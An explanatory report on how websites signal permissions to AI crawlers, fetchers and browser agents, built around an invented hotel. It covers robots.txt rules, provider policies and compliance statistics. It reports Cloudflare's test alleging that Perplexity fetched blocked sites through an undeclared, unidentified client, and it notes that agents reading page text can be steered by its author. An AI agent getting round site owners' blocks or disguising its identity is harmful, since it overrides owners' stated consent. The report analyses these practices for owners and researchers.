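# Machine-readable permission signals for AI agents on the web

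## How a website tells software what it may do

A permission signal is a website's machine-readable statement of what automated visitors may do. The best known is robots.txt, a text file introduced in 1994 that lists which parts of a site a program may and may not fetch. Newer signals concern AI training, AI assistants that read a page to answer a question, and AI agents that fill in forms. Some of these signals are requests that a program can ignore, while others are part of mechanisms that block access.

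Interest in permission signals has grown because more of the web's visitors are now software. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, put non-human traffic at more than half of all internet traffic in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). That total includes all bots. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI agents for access, cites similar totals from the security firm Imperva (51 percent of web traffic in 2024 and above 53 percent in 2025) and notes that they do not isolate AI agents. Figures specific to AI are consistent with this change. By Cloudflare's count, AI training accounted for 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that DataDome measured a 41.5 percent rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026. Cloudflare and DataDome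 both sell tools for managing bots, which is a reason to trust the overall trend more than the exact figures.

### A hotel with four wishes

Take an invented hotel with twenty rooms and its own website. Pages under /rooms describe the rooms, /availability has a calendar that guests can search by date, and /book has a booking form that ends in a payment page. The owner has four wishes:

- the site should appear in search results;
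- its text and photographs should stay out of AI training;
- AI agents should be able to check which rooms are free;
- no agent should pay for a booking until a human being has confirmed it.

In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a travel-booking assistant that may check seat availability but should not confirm or pay without human approval. They argue that websites have no standard way to express such a policy, so many owners block every automated visitor they can detect. A hotel that did this would lose its place in search results, along with any guest whose assistant could not see its calendar.

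### What happens in a web request

To load a web page, the client (the program requesting the page) sends a request, and the server (the computer that holds the site) sends back a response. *HTTP Semantics*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets out the rules for this exchange. A request for the hotel's room descriptions starts with a method and a path, GET /rooms, followed by header lines. One of those lines is the user-agent string, which the client uses to identify itself.

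The response opens with a three-digit code. 200 means the page follows. 401 means the request lacked valid credentials, such as a password, and 403 means the server refuses the request. 404 means there is no such page, though a server may also send it to hide a page that exists. The standard reserves 402, "Payment Required", for future use.

The client writes its own user-agent string and can put anything in it. Fielding and colleagues discourage programs from using each other's names, but the only consequence they give is that the server can assume the client wants a page tailored to the program it imitates. This rule is sensible when the string only affects layout and compatibility, but it is a poor basis for permission.

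Even a truthful string can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's search crawler sends one full of references to Chrome, Safari and the Macintosh, with its name, OAI-SearchBot, near the end. Some other crawlers give no name at all. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI search services questions about pages on their own test sites and logged the requests that arrived. Requests from xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, carried the string of an ordinary macOS browser. The researchers could recognise them only because they had put a different tag in the web address they gave each service. A site owner has no such tag, but can compare the sender's network address with a list if the company publishes one, as OpenAI and Google do.

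### Crawlers, fetchers and browser agents

A crawler collects pages in bulk on its operator's schedule, for a search index or for training. OpenAI runs a separate crawler for each purpose. OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, and GPTBot gathers pages that may go into training its models. The hotel can allow one and disallow the other. If it allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Many operators do not split the work this way. Cloudflare puts mixed-use crawlers, which combine search, training and agent use, at over 36 percent of crawler activity. A rule about who may fetch pages cannot satisfy both of the hotel's first two wishes when the crawler is mixed-use.

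A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page because a person has just asked an AI assistant something. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT whether a hotel takes dogs, a program named ChatGPT-User requests the relevant page, and the model uses its text to write an answer. Retrieving web content to support an answer in this way is called grounding. Unlike training, it doesn't change the model itself. In Cloudflare's traffic data for July 2025, requests from ChatGPT-User followed a daily cycle, as they would if people's questions were driving them, while training crawls were erratic.

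A "user-triggered" fetch can serve more than one user, however. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store the pages they fetch and use the copies to answer other people's questions. A page fetched to answer one guest's question about dogs can also be used to answer later guests, and the hotel's server will log only one request. If the hotel then changes its policy on dogs, the old answer can persist for half an hour, or for a day or more.

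A browser agent clicks, types and submits forms on websites to carry out a person's task. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes how this works. In some agents, software around the language model converts the page into text and gives each button and field an identifier. The model outputs an action, such as a click on element 1582, and the software performs it. Other agents use a picture of the page, and the model supplies screen coordinates. After each action, the software captures the new state of the page and the cycle repeats.

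AI agents can readily book a hotel room. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and gave seven browser agents three tasks on it. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes. Agents are also hard to recognise from their requests. Many use a browser built on Chromium, the code Chrome is based on, so they send a generic browser's user-agent string. Some also run on the user's own computer and connect from a home network, so their requests to a hotel's server look much like the guest's own.

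Not all companies define these categories the same way. Google defines a fetcher as a program that typically makes a single request on a user's behalf. Yet its list of user-triggered fetchers includes both a program that generates link previews for text messages and Google-Agent, which navigates websites and performs actions. A booking takes many requests. If the hotel writes a rule for "fetchers" in Google's sense, the rule covers both a program that only loads the front page and one that can fill in the payment form.

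### Fetching, using and acting

The hotel may have different wishes about fetching, use and acting. Fetching means retrieving a page. Use means later putting its content into a search index, a training set or an AI answer. Acting means operating the site's controls, such as by searching the calendar, submitting the booking form or paying.

| The hotel's wish | What a signal would have to govern | Visitors it mainly concerns |
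|---|---|---|
| Appear in search results | Fetching, and use in a search index | Crawlers |
| Stay out of AI training | Use after the fetch | Any program that takes a copy |
| Let agents check rooms | Acting: searching the calendar | Browser agents, sometimes fetchers |
| Human confirmation before payment | Acting, on a condition | Browser agents |

HTTP already distinguishes roughly between fetching and acting. GET is a "safe" method, meaning the client is requesting only to read. POST sends data to the server for processing, as when a guest submits a form. Fielding and colleagues explain that this distinction lets people run programs that retrieve pages automatically without fear of causing harm. It works only if the site's builder follows it. If an ordinary link triggers a deletion, a crawler that follows every link will delete things, and under the standard the site's owner is responsible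 for preventing that. The distinction also doesn't fit the hotel very well. A calendar search may use POST even though it changes nothing, so limiting agents to GET could stop them from checking rooms as well as from paying.

Use of the content is a different kind of problem, because it happens on somebody else's computers. The hotel can see that GPTBot downloaded a photograph, but not whether the photograph went into a training set. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that a publisher that charges for each fetch cannot tell how many answers used the fetched content.

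Most signals cover only one of three things: crawling, data use or actions. Marro and colleagues list robots.txt as the signal for crawling and the vocabulary that the AIPREF working group is drafting as the signal for data use. They found no existing signal for actions, so they propose their own, agent-permissions.json.

### Where a signal gets its force

A website can state a preference, such as a line in robots.txt, which software can ignore. It can also use an access control, such as a login page, which refuses any request that fails its conditions. Owners who confuse the two think they have blocked access when they have only asked software to stay away.

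Notices can work, though. Marro and colleagues observe that crawlers can technically ignore robots.txt, but the major search engines have consistently followed it, which kept the damage from rule-breakers tolerable. They attribute this to incentives: search engines and websites both gain from orderly crawling, whereas a scraper that wants as much data as possible gains nothing from restraint and often ignores the file. By that reasoning, the hotel can expect more cooperation from an assistant that brings it bookings than from a training crawler, which, as *terms.txt* notes, sends no visitors back by design.

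A server can block an agent without the agent's cooperation, but only if it can identify the agent. The hotel's server can return a 403 to every request that bears the name GPTBot, but this won't stop a program that identifies itself as Safari. Owners who cannot tell one agent from another often block them all with 403 responses, strict rate limits, and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Marro and colleagues add that a firewall offers no standard way to communicate what is allowed. An agent that receives a 403 at /book, for example, cannot tell from that response that it may use /availability. Blocking also cannot control how an agent uses content, such as the hotel's photograph, once the server has sent it.

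The remaining source of force is law, which can back a preference as well as an access control. A contract or statute may attach consequences to a notice that would otherwise have none. Article 4(3) of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, for example, allows for rights holders to reserve the right to mine their text and data "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The legal weight of the hotel's preference about training may therefore depend on what "machine-readable" means.

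### What "machine-readable" requires

People use "machine-readable" loosely, usually for anything in a tidy file format. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) breaks the term into five properties and gives a test for each. Vaughan works at the Common Crawl Foundation, which crawls the web, and has clearly thought about programs that must decide billions of times what a website permits.

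Parseability and interpretability are properties of the statement itself. A statement is parseable if a formal grammar determines whether it is valid, so that every conforming program recovers the same structure from it. If the hotel pastes its terms of service into a file in JSON, a common format for structured data, programs will all parse the file the same way, but the terms will still be one long string of legal prose. A statement is interpretable if each of its terms has an identified, published definition. A specification defines the AIPREF term "train-ai", but readers would have to guess the meaning of a field the hotel invented, such as "may_train".

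Whether a permission statement is discoverable, actionable and verifiable depends on the circumstances. A statement is discoverable if a program can find it from the page's address by a general method, without special knowledge of the site. A robots.txt file meets this test because it is always at the same path, but a terms page linked only from the footer does not.

An actionable statement must settle a particular program's next decision without a human to interpret it. A training crawler can act on "Training forbidden", but a search crawler can't, because the statement doesn't cover search. No program can act on "Use must be fair", because no program can check fairness. Vaughan allows conditional answers if the program can check the condition, so the hotel's payment rule could in principle qualify, because an agent's software can check whether its user pressed a confirm button. The hotel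 would still have to trust the agent to report this truthfully.

Nearly every existing signal lacks verifiability, which requires proof that the statement comes from someone entitled to speak for the site and that nobody has altered it. A robots.txt file offers weak evidence of origin, because only a party that controls the site can place it there, but copies of the site's content do not carry that evidence. When a preference travels separately from the content, a program that finds none cannot tell whether the owner never set one or an intermediary removed it. C2PA, which attaches signed records to media files, is the only system in Vaughan's survey that detects tampering, but it proves only who signed a statement, not whether the signer had the right to make it.

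Robots.txt does well on these tests, but its scope is narrow. Software can find and parse the file, and its few terms have fixed meanings, but none covers how content may be used once fetched. Vaughan's draft describes the vocabulary as confined to "access control", meaning rules about which paths a crawler may fetch. The file states these rules but cannot block a crawler that ignores them.

Vaughan deliberately sets no pass mark. If there were one, an owner could claim success just for having a valid JSON file, and an AI company could dismiss a clear opt-out because it was unsigned, even though it still shows what the owner wants.

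The draft is more contestable where it rules out using language models to meet any of the five tests. Vaughan objects that a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, may be confidently wrong about what the terms permit, and can be manipulated by whoever writes them. These objections seem decisive for a crawler, which would in any case need too much computation to read every site's terms. But a browser agent visiting one hotel's site is already using its model to read the page and find the booking form, so reading a sentence that asks agents to check with the guest before paying would take almost no extra computation. The danger of manipulation remains, because an agent that obeys text telling it to stop may also obey text telling it to go ahead.

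Vaughan's document is only an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for six months at most, its author may replace it at any time, and it carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. Vaughan's first version, dated 3 July 2026, arranged the five properties as a ladder from least to most demanding. Vaughan dropped the ladder in the version of 24 July, after a discussion at an IETF meeting. That version expires on 25 January 2027 and is an individual submission, with no working group behind it. The AIPREF drafts do have a working group behind them, but they are still drafts, and a company that ignores them is not violating any standard. *HTTP Semantics*, by contrast, is an Internet Standard, and the IETF published a specification for robots.txt in 2022,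 twenty-eight years after the file first came into use.

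## robots.txt and pages fetched at a user's request

Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed robots.txt in February 1994 because crawlers were overwhelming his website (Illyes, *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*). Members of a robots mailing list agreed on a format by 30 June. Their text described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining robots.txt*). Interpretations of the format diverged over the next 25 years.

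In 2019 Google and Koster submitted a draft to the IETF, which published the result in September 2022 as RFC 9309, part of its "Request for Comments" series of specifications. The document, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), kept the 1994 rules and added instructions for errors, caching and file size. Koster's three co-authors all worked at Google.

### How a crawler reads the file

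A crawler that follows the protocol requests /robots.txt before it fetches anything else. The file must be at the top level of the site, with its name in lower case. It covers only the host that serves it, so if the hotel moved its booking form to a subdomain, the subdomain would need its own file.

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more "user-agent" lines that name crawlers, followed by rules that allow or disallow a path. A crawler looks for its own name, ignoring case. If several groups name it, it combines their rules. If none does, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no such group, no rules apply to it. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group completely.

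The crawler then compares the path it wants with each rule in its group, starting from the first character. "Disallow: /book" covers /book, /book/payment and even /booklet.pdf, because all three begin with the same five characters. It doesn't cover /Book, because paths are case-sensitive. When several rules match, the longest one applies, regardless of its position in the group. If an allow rule and a disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the allow rule. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page. Owners can also use an asterisk within a path for any run of characters, and a dollar sign to mark the end of the path.

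Sometimes the crawler can't get the file at all, and what it should do then depends on the error:

- If the server answers with a code from 400 to 499, such as 404, the file counts as unavailable and the crawler may fetch anything on the site.
- If the server answers with a code from 500 to 599, or the network fails, the file counts as unreachable and the crawler must assume that the owner disallows everything. After a long period, for which Koster and colleagues suggest 30 days, it may act as if there were no file or go on using an old copy.

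If the hotel answers every request from a crawler with a 403, including the request for robots.txt, the RFC allows the crawler to fetch whatever it can reach, because a 403 falls in the 400 range. The 403s still block the crawler, but only while the server recognises it. Anthropic similarly warns owners that blocking its network addresses may not secure a lasting opt-out, because its bots then cannot read the opt-out in robots.txt.

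A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt but should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours, so a change may not take effect for a day. If some lines are malformed, the crawler must still follow the ones it can parse. A misspelt rule may therefore be hard to notice, because it does nothing while the rest of the file works.

Koster and colleagues use "MUST" for many of these steps, but they introduce the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor". They also state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization." Listing a private path in robots.txt can reveal that it exists, because anyone can read the file.

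### The hotel's file

The hotel's owner could start with this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /book

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
Allow: /rooms
Allow: /availability
```

The second group names GPTBot, a training crawler, so GPTBot ignores the first group. The same rule applies to ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler. Every path begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" matches every page on the site, and both crawlers may fetch only robots.txt itself.

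The owner can block only the training crawlers they know by name. A training crawler that the file doesn't mention follows the rules for the first group, and may take all the room descriptions and photographs. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) reports that four large providers have announced a shared opt-out from training, which would shorten the list of names the owner needs. It adds that an opt-out affects only future training, since models keep what they have already learned.

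The file doesn't name Googlebot, Google's search crawler, so Googlebot uses the first group. No rule there matches /rooms or /availability, so it may fetch both, but it may not fetch /book. This lets the hotel appear in search results, but /book could still be listed too. Rijo cites an explanation by Google's John Mueller that Google can list a page it may not fetch if other sites link to it. Adding a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines not to list a page, would not help because Googlebot would have to fetch /book to see the tag.

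Suppose the owner later adds a group for Googlebot with a single rule, to hide an old brochure. Googlebot then stops using the first group, so it may fetch /book unless the owner repeats the /book rule in the new group. According to Fox, blocking Googlebot altogether also blocks Brave, the search engine that Claude uses.

A guest asks ChatGPT whether the hotel has a room on 4 March, and ChatGPT-User, a user-triggered fetcher, needs to load /availability?date=2027-03-04. Both "Disallow: /" and "Allow: /availability" in its robots.txt group match that path. The allow rule applies because it matches thirteen characters and the disallow rule matches only one, so the fetcher may load the calendar. Only "Disallow: /" matches /book and the hotel's front page (/), so both are closed to the fetcher, though the owner probably didn't mean to close the front page. Adding "Allow: /$" would open the front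 page and nothing else.

These rules can't express the hotel's fourth wish, which is to allow access to /book on the condition that a guest confirms the payment. The owner can only allow or disallow /book, and disallowing it also turns away an assistant whose user is ready to confirm. The last group may also have no effect, because OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT-User will follow it.

### The exception for user requests

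OpenAI tells site owners that when ChatGPT-User visits a page, "robots.txt rules may not apply", because a user initiated the visit. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" for the same reason. On this view, the fetcher acts in place of the user's browser, and people have never had to check robots.txt before opening a page in a browser.

RFC 9309 doesn't settle whether robots.txt applies to pages fetched at a user's request. It defines crawlers as "automated clients", which seems to include ChatGPT-User. But its example is a search engine that follows links from page to page, which is not much like fetching one page for one person.

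The exception also covers quite different cases. Google-NotebookLM, which collects sources for Google's research assistant, fetches addresses that the user has supplied, much as a browser does. ChatGPT-User may visit a page because somebody asked a question, even if that person didn't name the page or has never heard of the site. Google-Agent can also operate the site's controls. Meta extends the exception to improving its own products, which the user didn't ask for. It describes Meta-ExternalFetcher as fetching links at a user's request, but also as supporting work such as "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", and states that the fetcher may "accordingly" bypass robots.txt.

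The table compares what six providers state about their main bots. The entries for Perplexity, an AI search company, are based on two Temso directory entries that describe the company's documentation, *Perplexity-User* and a companion entry on PerplexityBot. The entry for Microsoft is based on Fox.

| Provider | Bot | Purpose | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | Training | Follows it |
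| | OAI-SearchBot | Search results in ChatGPT | Follows it |
| | OAI-AdsBot | Checking pages submitted as ads | Follows it |
| | ChatGPT-User | Pages for users' questions | Rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Training | Follows it |
| | Claude-SearchBot | Search | Follows it |
| | Claude-User | Pages for users' questions | Follows it |
| Google | Googlebot | Search | Always follows it for automatic crawls |
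| | AdsBot | Checking advertisers' pages | Ignores the asterisk group, with the advertiser's permission |
| | Google-NotebookLM | Sources that users supply | Generally ignores it |
| | Google-Agent | Browsing and acting for users | Generally ignores it |
| Perplexity, per Temso | PerplexityBot | Search | Follows it |
| | Perplexity-User | Pages for users' questions | Generally ignores it |
| Microsoft, per Fox | Bingbot | Search | Follows it |
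| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Training, and indexing for products | Follows it |
| | Meta-WebIndexer | Search results in Meta AI | Follows it |
| | Meta-ExternalAds | Advertising and business products | Follows it |
| | FacebookExternalHit | Previews of shared links | Follows it, but may bypass it for security or integrity checks |
| | Meta-ExternalFetcher | Links that users request, and work on AI agents | May bypass it |

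The providers agree about training and search but differ over fetches made at a user's request. Of the five providers in the table with a fetcher of this kind, only Anthropic states that it follows robots.txt. A site owner can disallow Claude-User by name, though Anthropic warns that this may make the site less visible to people who search through Claude. The hotel's file above has no group for Claude-User, so Claude-User would follow the first group and not fetch /book.

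Anthropic's commitment covers the three bots in the table. Anthropic separately documents Claude-Agent, its name for the hosted browsers in which Claude carries out tasks, so the hotel shouldn't assume that a rule for Claude-User also applies to an agent that fills in forms.

This issue mostly doesn't arise with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Fox explains that Copilot builds answers from pages already in a search index, so a guest's question about the hotel need not trigger a fetch. Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, work the same way. The owner influences such answers through search settings and tags on the pages.

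For fetchers that ignore robots.txt, Fox advises returning a 403 to requests with their user-agent strings. This works for fetchers that identify themselves accurately and stop when refused. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing neither.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

The dispute began when Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still access content they had blocked it from. They had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules to block both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, and they could see the blocks working.

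Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe a test Cloudflare ran. Cloudflare bought several new domains that were hard to discover and that no search engine had indexed. On each, it put a robots.txt file disallowing all automated visitors, and it added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared bots. Cloudflare staff then asked Perplexity about the sites, and Perplexity gave detailed information about their content.

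Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, Perplexity kept fetching pages through a client that did not identify itself. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day from the declared fetcher. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared client too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other websites. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic for its customers.

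Perplexity denied the accusation and developed its explanation over the following days. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, first called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch". According to Storyboard18's *Cloudflare accuses AI startup Perplexity of bypassing anti-scraping rules*, Dwyer said that the screenshots did not show Perplexity accessing any content and that the bot in question "isn't even ours".

According to It's FOSS's *Is Perplexity a Shameless AI Company* (2025), Perplexity argued in a later, longer reply that it visits websites only when users ask specific questions, and that it neither stores the content nor trains on it. It also argued that Cloudflare had misread its limited use of Browserbase, an outside browser service. Slashdot's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare's Accusations of 'Stealth' AI Scraping Are Based On Embarrassing Errors* quotes Perplexity calling Cloudflare's systems "fundamentally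 inadequate" for telling legitimate AI assistants from threats.

These replies leave much unexplained. The exception for user requests, if one accepts it, explains why Perplexity disregarded robots.txt, but not why it would fetch a page after the site had blocked its fetcher. The test sites used both robots.txt and blocking. The claim about Browserbase mainly concerns how much of the traffic was Perplexity's. Even if Cloudflare's daily totals were far too high, that wouldn't explain how Perplexity got details about unindexed sites.

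Cloudflare's account also has gaps. The company sells the blocking tools its post recommends, and the post omits the numbers of test domains and questions. The result on the test domains is still fairly convincing evidence that Perplexity obtained pages their owner had both disallowed and tried to block. The estimate of 3 to 6 million requests a day is much less certain, because it depends on Cloudflare's own method for recognising traffic that does not identify itself, which outsiders could not check from the post.

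### OpenAI's change of wording

Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT and presented OpenAI as a model of good behaviour. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, found that the site disallowed it, and stopped. When Cloudflare replaced the rule with a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again. Cloudflare saw no further attempts under other names.

Four months later, on 9 December 2025, OpenAI changed its documentation. The earlier version had applied the phrase "the following robots.txt tags" to GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. The new version named only the first two as tags that site owners could use, and added the sentence about rules that "may not apply". PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* credits Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, with discovering the change.

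The new wording, that robots.txt "may not apply", is compatible with ChatGPT-User following the file always, sometimes or never. PPC Land reads it more strongly, to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore robots.txt. The ambiguity is arguably worse for the hotel than a plain refusal, since the owner can't tell whether the ChatGPT-User group is worth writing. By August 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) had reported new data showing the fetcher reaching sites that had disallowed it.

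Owners can easily miss the distinction. OpenAI still states in its help page for advertisers that its crawlers respect robots.txt and that crawling "will stop immediately" if the file disallows it. This is consistent with the other page only because OpenAI does not count ChatGPT-User as a crawler.

Anthropic published a description of three separate bots around 20 February 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI's change, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026). The two companies have very similar products but tell site owners different things about the same kind of visit, and RFC 9309 is too vague about what a crawler is to show that either company has misread it.

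### What the "Crawler best practices" draft asks

The April 2026 Internet-Draft *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026) proposes six rules for crawlers and their operators. A crawler must respect robots.txt, identify itself in its user-agent string, avoid disrupting the sites it visits, and support caching so that it does not fetch the same page needlessly. Its operator must publish the network addresses it crawls from and a page that explains how the operator uses the data and how to block the crawler.

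Crawlers should not try to get past logins, CAPTCHAs or paywalls unless the owner agrees. They should mainly use GET requests, which would keep them from submitting the hotel's booking form. They should slow down when the server returns errors and, where they can, visit when few people are using the site.

Illyes and colleagues say the vast majority of large crawlers already work this way, though they give no figures. The draft lets research crawlers, and crawlers that have a contract with a site, depart from any of the practices if they document why. It has little formal weight. It was due to expire on 23 October 2026, and the IETF lists an earlier version as expired and archived.

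Even if the IETF adopted the draft, it would not clearly settle the dispute about user requests. The draft defines a crawler as a program that retrieves pages "without direct human initiation of individual requests". If a guest pastes a hotel's address into an assistant, the guest has initiated that request, so the assistant is not crawling. The definition is less clear when a guest asks for a quiet hotel near the harbour and the assistant opens a dozen websites, because the guest started the search but chose none of the pages. Those fetches could count as crawling, in which case robots.txt would apply to them, but OpenAI and Google would presumably prefer to treat the guest's question as initiating each request.

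## Measurements of whether AI bots obey robots.txt

Researchers can measure whether bots obey robots.txt by setting up a website, publishing a rule and recording which bots break it. They can also compare the requests in existing sites' logs with those sites' rules. A test site gives clean evidence about a few bots, while logs cover far more traffic. However, most recent log figures come from companies that sell products to website owners who worry about bots.

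### Experiments and academic studies

In one academic experiment, researchers tested three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, and bots complied less as the rules tightened. Bots that collect data for search engine optimisation complied most, search engine crawlers were among the worst, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers fell in between. The researchers attributed some violations to spoofing, in which a program sends the user-agent string of a more compliant bot.

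Compliance could fall in this way even if no bot ever read the file. If a bot picks pages at random and never opens robots.txt, about nine in ten of its requests will comply by chance when the file closes a tenth of the site, and none will when the file closes the whole site. Checking whether a bot changes what it fetches after the file changes is more informative.

The poor result for search crawlers is odd, since Google says Googlebot always follows robots.txt on automatic crawls. One possible reason is disagreement about what counts as a rule. Some site owners add a "crawl-delay" line to get bots to pause between requests, but Rijo notes that it never entered the specification and that Google ignores it. Any study that tests crawl delays will therefore record Googlebot as noncompliant.

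The largest AI companies' crawlers have complied better than AI bots as a whole. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed robots.txt as written. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier findings that major AI crawlers generally respect the file and that AI bots as a whole comply only moderately. Both findings can be true because "AI bots" also includes lesser-known companies' bots and bots that falsely identify themselves as a well-known company's crawler.

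The evidence on ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher, is less consistent. A study of 18 bots and 582,281 robots.txt files found cases of ChatGPT-User fetching restricted content, but in Cloudflare's August 2025 test it read robots.txt and stopped. The same study found that language models had memorised text from restricted domains. This is weaker evidence of a violation, because a model may have been trained on the text before the site owner added the rule, or on a copy from another site.

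A controlled test can show that a company's software gets around robots.txt rules, as Corral and colleagues argued Perplexity's does, but tests on a handful of sites can't show how often this happens across the web.

### TollBit's traffic figures

Most of the rates journalists quote come from TollBit, which monitors bots on publishers' websites. TollBit also sells a paywall for bots and agents, licensed access to content for AI companies, and analytics, so it gains when publishers believe robots.txt is failing. Its latest report, *State of the Bots: The Bad Bots* (2026), covers the first half of 2026.

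Two figures from TollBit's report spread in August 2026: about 15 percent of AI fetchers in Europe had ignored robots.txt, and ChatGPT-User had reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it. Southern took both figures from the report, and PPC Land took them from Southern, so they are not separate findings. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, TollBit's sample had 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European.

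Accounts of the report differ on what TollBit counted. Southern describes the 15 percent as a share of the AI page fetchers identified on European sites. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes it as a share of AI bot requests across European and North American sites together. Darth Sahara also gives figures of 54 percent for ChatGPT-User, 48 percent for ByteDance's Bytespider and 42 percent for PerplexityBot, but describes them as shares of recorded cases. Southern's version is probably more reliable, because Darth Sahara lists another news site as the source.

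The share of sites with a violation can differ greatly from the share of requests that are violations. If ChatGPT-User fetches a thousand pages from a site and robots.txt disallows only one of them, the site counts in full towards the share of sites with a violation, even though only 0.1 percent of the requests were violations.

The accounts also define a bypass differently. Southern reports that TollBit counts any request to a disallowed address, whatever the operator's policy, so a request that receives a 403 error still counts. Darth Sahara reports that TollBit counts only successful requests, so the figure would depend partly on whether the website's server returns the page. HasData, a web-scraping company, found that 39.5 percent of sites that disallowed GPTBot served it anyway.

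TollBit's regional comparison is even less reliable. Digiday reports that bots ignored the median European site's instructions nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. TollBit's co-founder Olivia Joslin speculated that AI companies want text in Europe's many languages. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news media association INMA, suggested a similar reason but added that the mix of publishers among TollBit's customers could also explain the gap.

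TollBit's earlier data support that caution. Its *State of the Bots* (2025) found that European sites received 27 percent fewer AI requests than American ones in the second quarter of that year. In the first half of 2026, the median European site received four times as many as the median North American site. Bots may have shifted toward European sites that quickly, but a change in the sample or averaging method could also produce such a reversal. Digiday adds that neither Cloudflare nor DataDome sees the same regional pattern, though their data cover the volume of bot traffic and not compliance.

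The table puts the 2026 figures beside earlier ones. Digiday is the source for the last quarter of 2025.

| Period | Rate | What it is a share of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.3% | All AI bot requests | TollBit |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% | All AI bot requests | TollBit |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% | All AI bot scrapes | Digiday |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 42% | Scrapes by ChatGPT-User | Digiday |
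| First half of 2026 | About 15% | AI page fetchers on European sites | Southern |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly half | European sites that name ChatGPT-User | Southern |

The 15 percent in Southern's account covers only page fetchers in Europe, so these figures don't show that violations halved after 2025. The rise from 3.3 to 30 percent is easier to interpret, but it could have happened without any bot changing its behaviour. A bot that has always ignored robots.txt commits more violations each time another site adds a rule against it. The overall rate also rises if fetchers that ignore the file make up a larger share of traffic. In 2025, TollBit found that visits from programs that fetch pages to answer questions were growing faster than other AI visits.

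Most of the quarter covered by the 42 percent figure for ChatGPT-User came before OpenAI changed its documentation on 9 December. The exception for user requests therefore can't account for most of these requests, unless other programs faked many of them.

### How one log gives several violation rates

Suppose the invented hotel uses the robots.txt file from the previous section. In one week, the hotel's server logs 1,000 page requests from programs that name themselves as AI bots:

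- OAI-SearchBot makes 590 requests for room pages, which the file allows.
- Claude-User makes 100 requests for room pages, which the file also allows.
- ChatGPT-User makes 170 requests for the calendar, which the file allows, and 130 for the front page, which it disallows.
- A program calling itself GPTBot makes 10 requests for room pages, which the file disallows. Its network addresses are not on OpenAI's published list, so the name is probably fake.

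In the same week, browser agents make 60 requests for /book, which the hotel's robots.txt disallows for any bot it doesn't name. The agents send Chrome's user-agent string, so the hotel mistakes them for human visitors.

| What the hotel counts | Disallowed requests | All requests counted | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every program that names itself as an AI bot | 140 | 1,000 | 14% |
| The same, without user-triggered fetchers | 10 | 600 | 1.7% |
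| The same, without the fake GPTBot as well | 0 | 590 | 0% |
| ChatGPT-User alone | 130 | 300 | 43% |
| Every named AI bot, plus the browser agents | 200 | 1,060 | 19% |

The hotel could defend either 14 percent or 1.7 percent. User-triggered fetches belong in the count if the hotel wants to know how often AI software disregards its robots.txt file. To measure how often crawlers break rules their providers have agreed to follow, it should leave out ChatGPT-User. Claude-User is harder to classify because it is user-triggered, but its provider promises to follow the file. Leaving out only ChatGPT-User gives 10 violations in 700 requests, or 1.4 percent.

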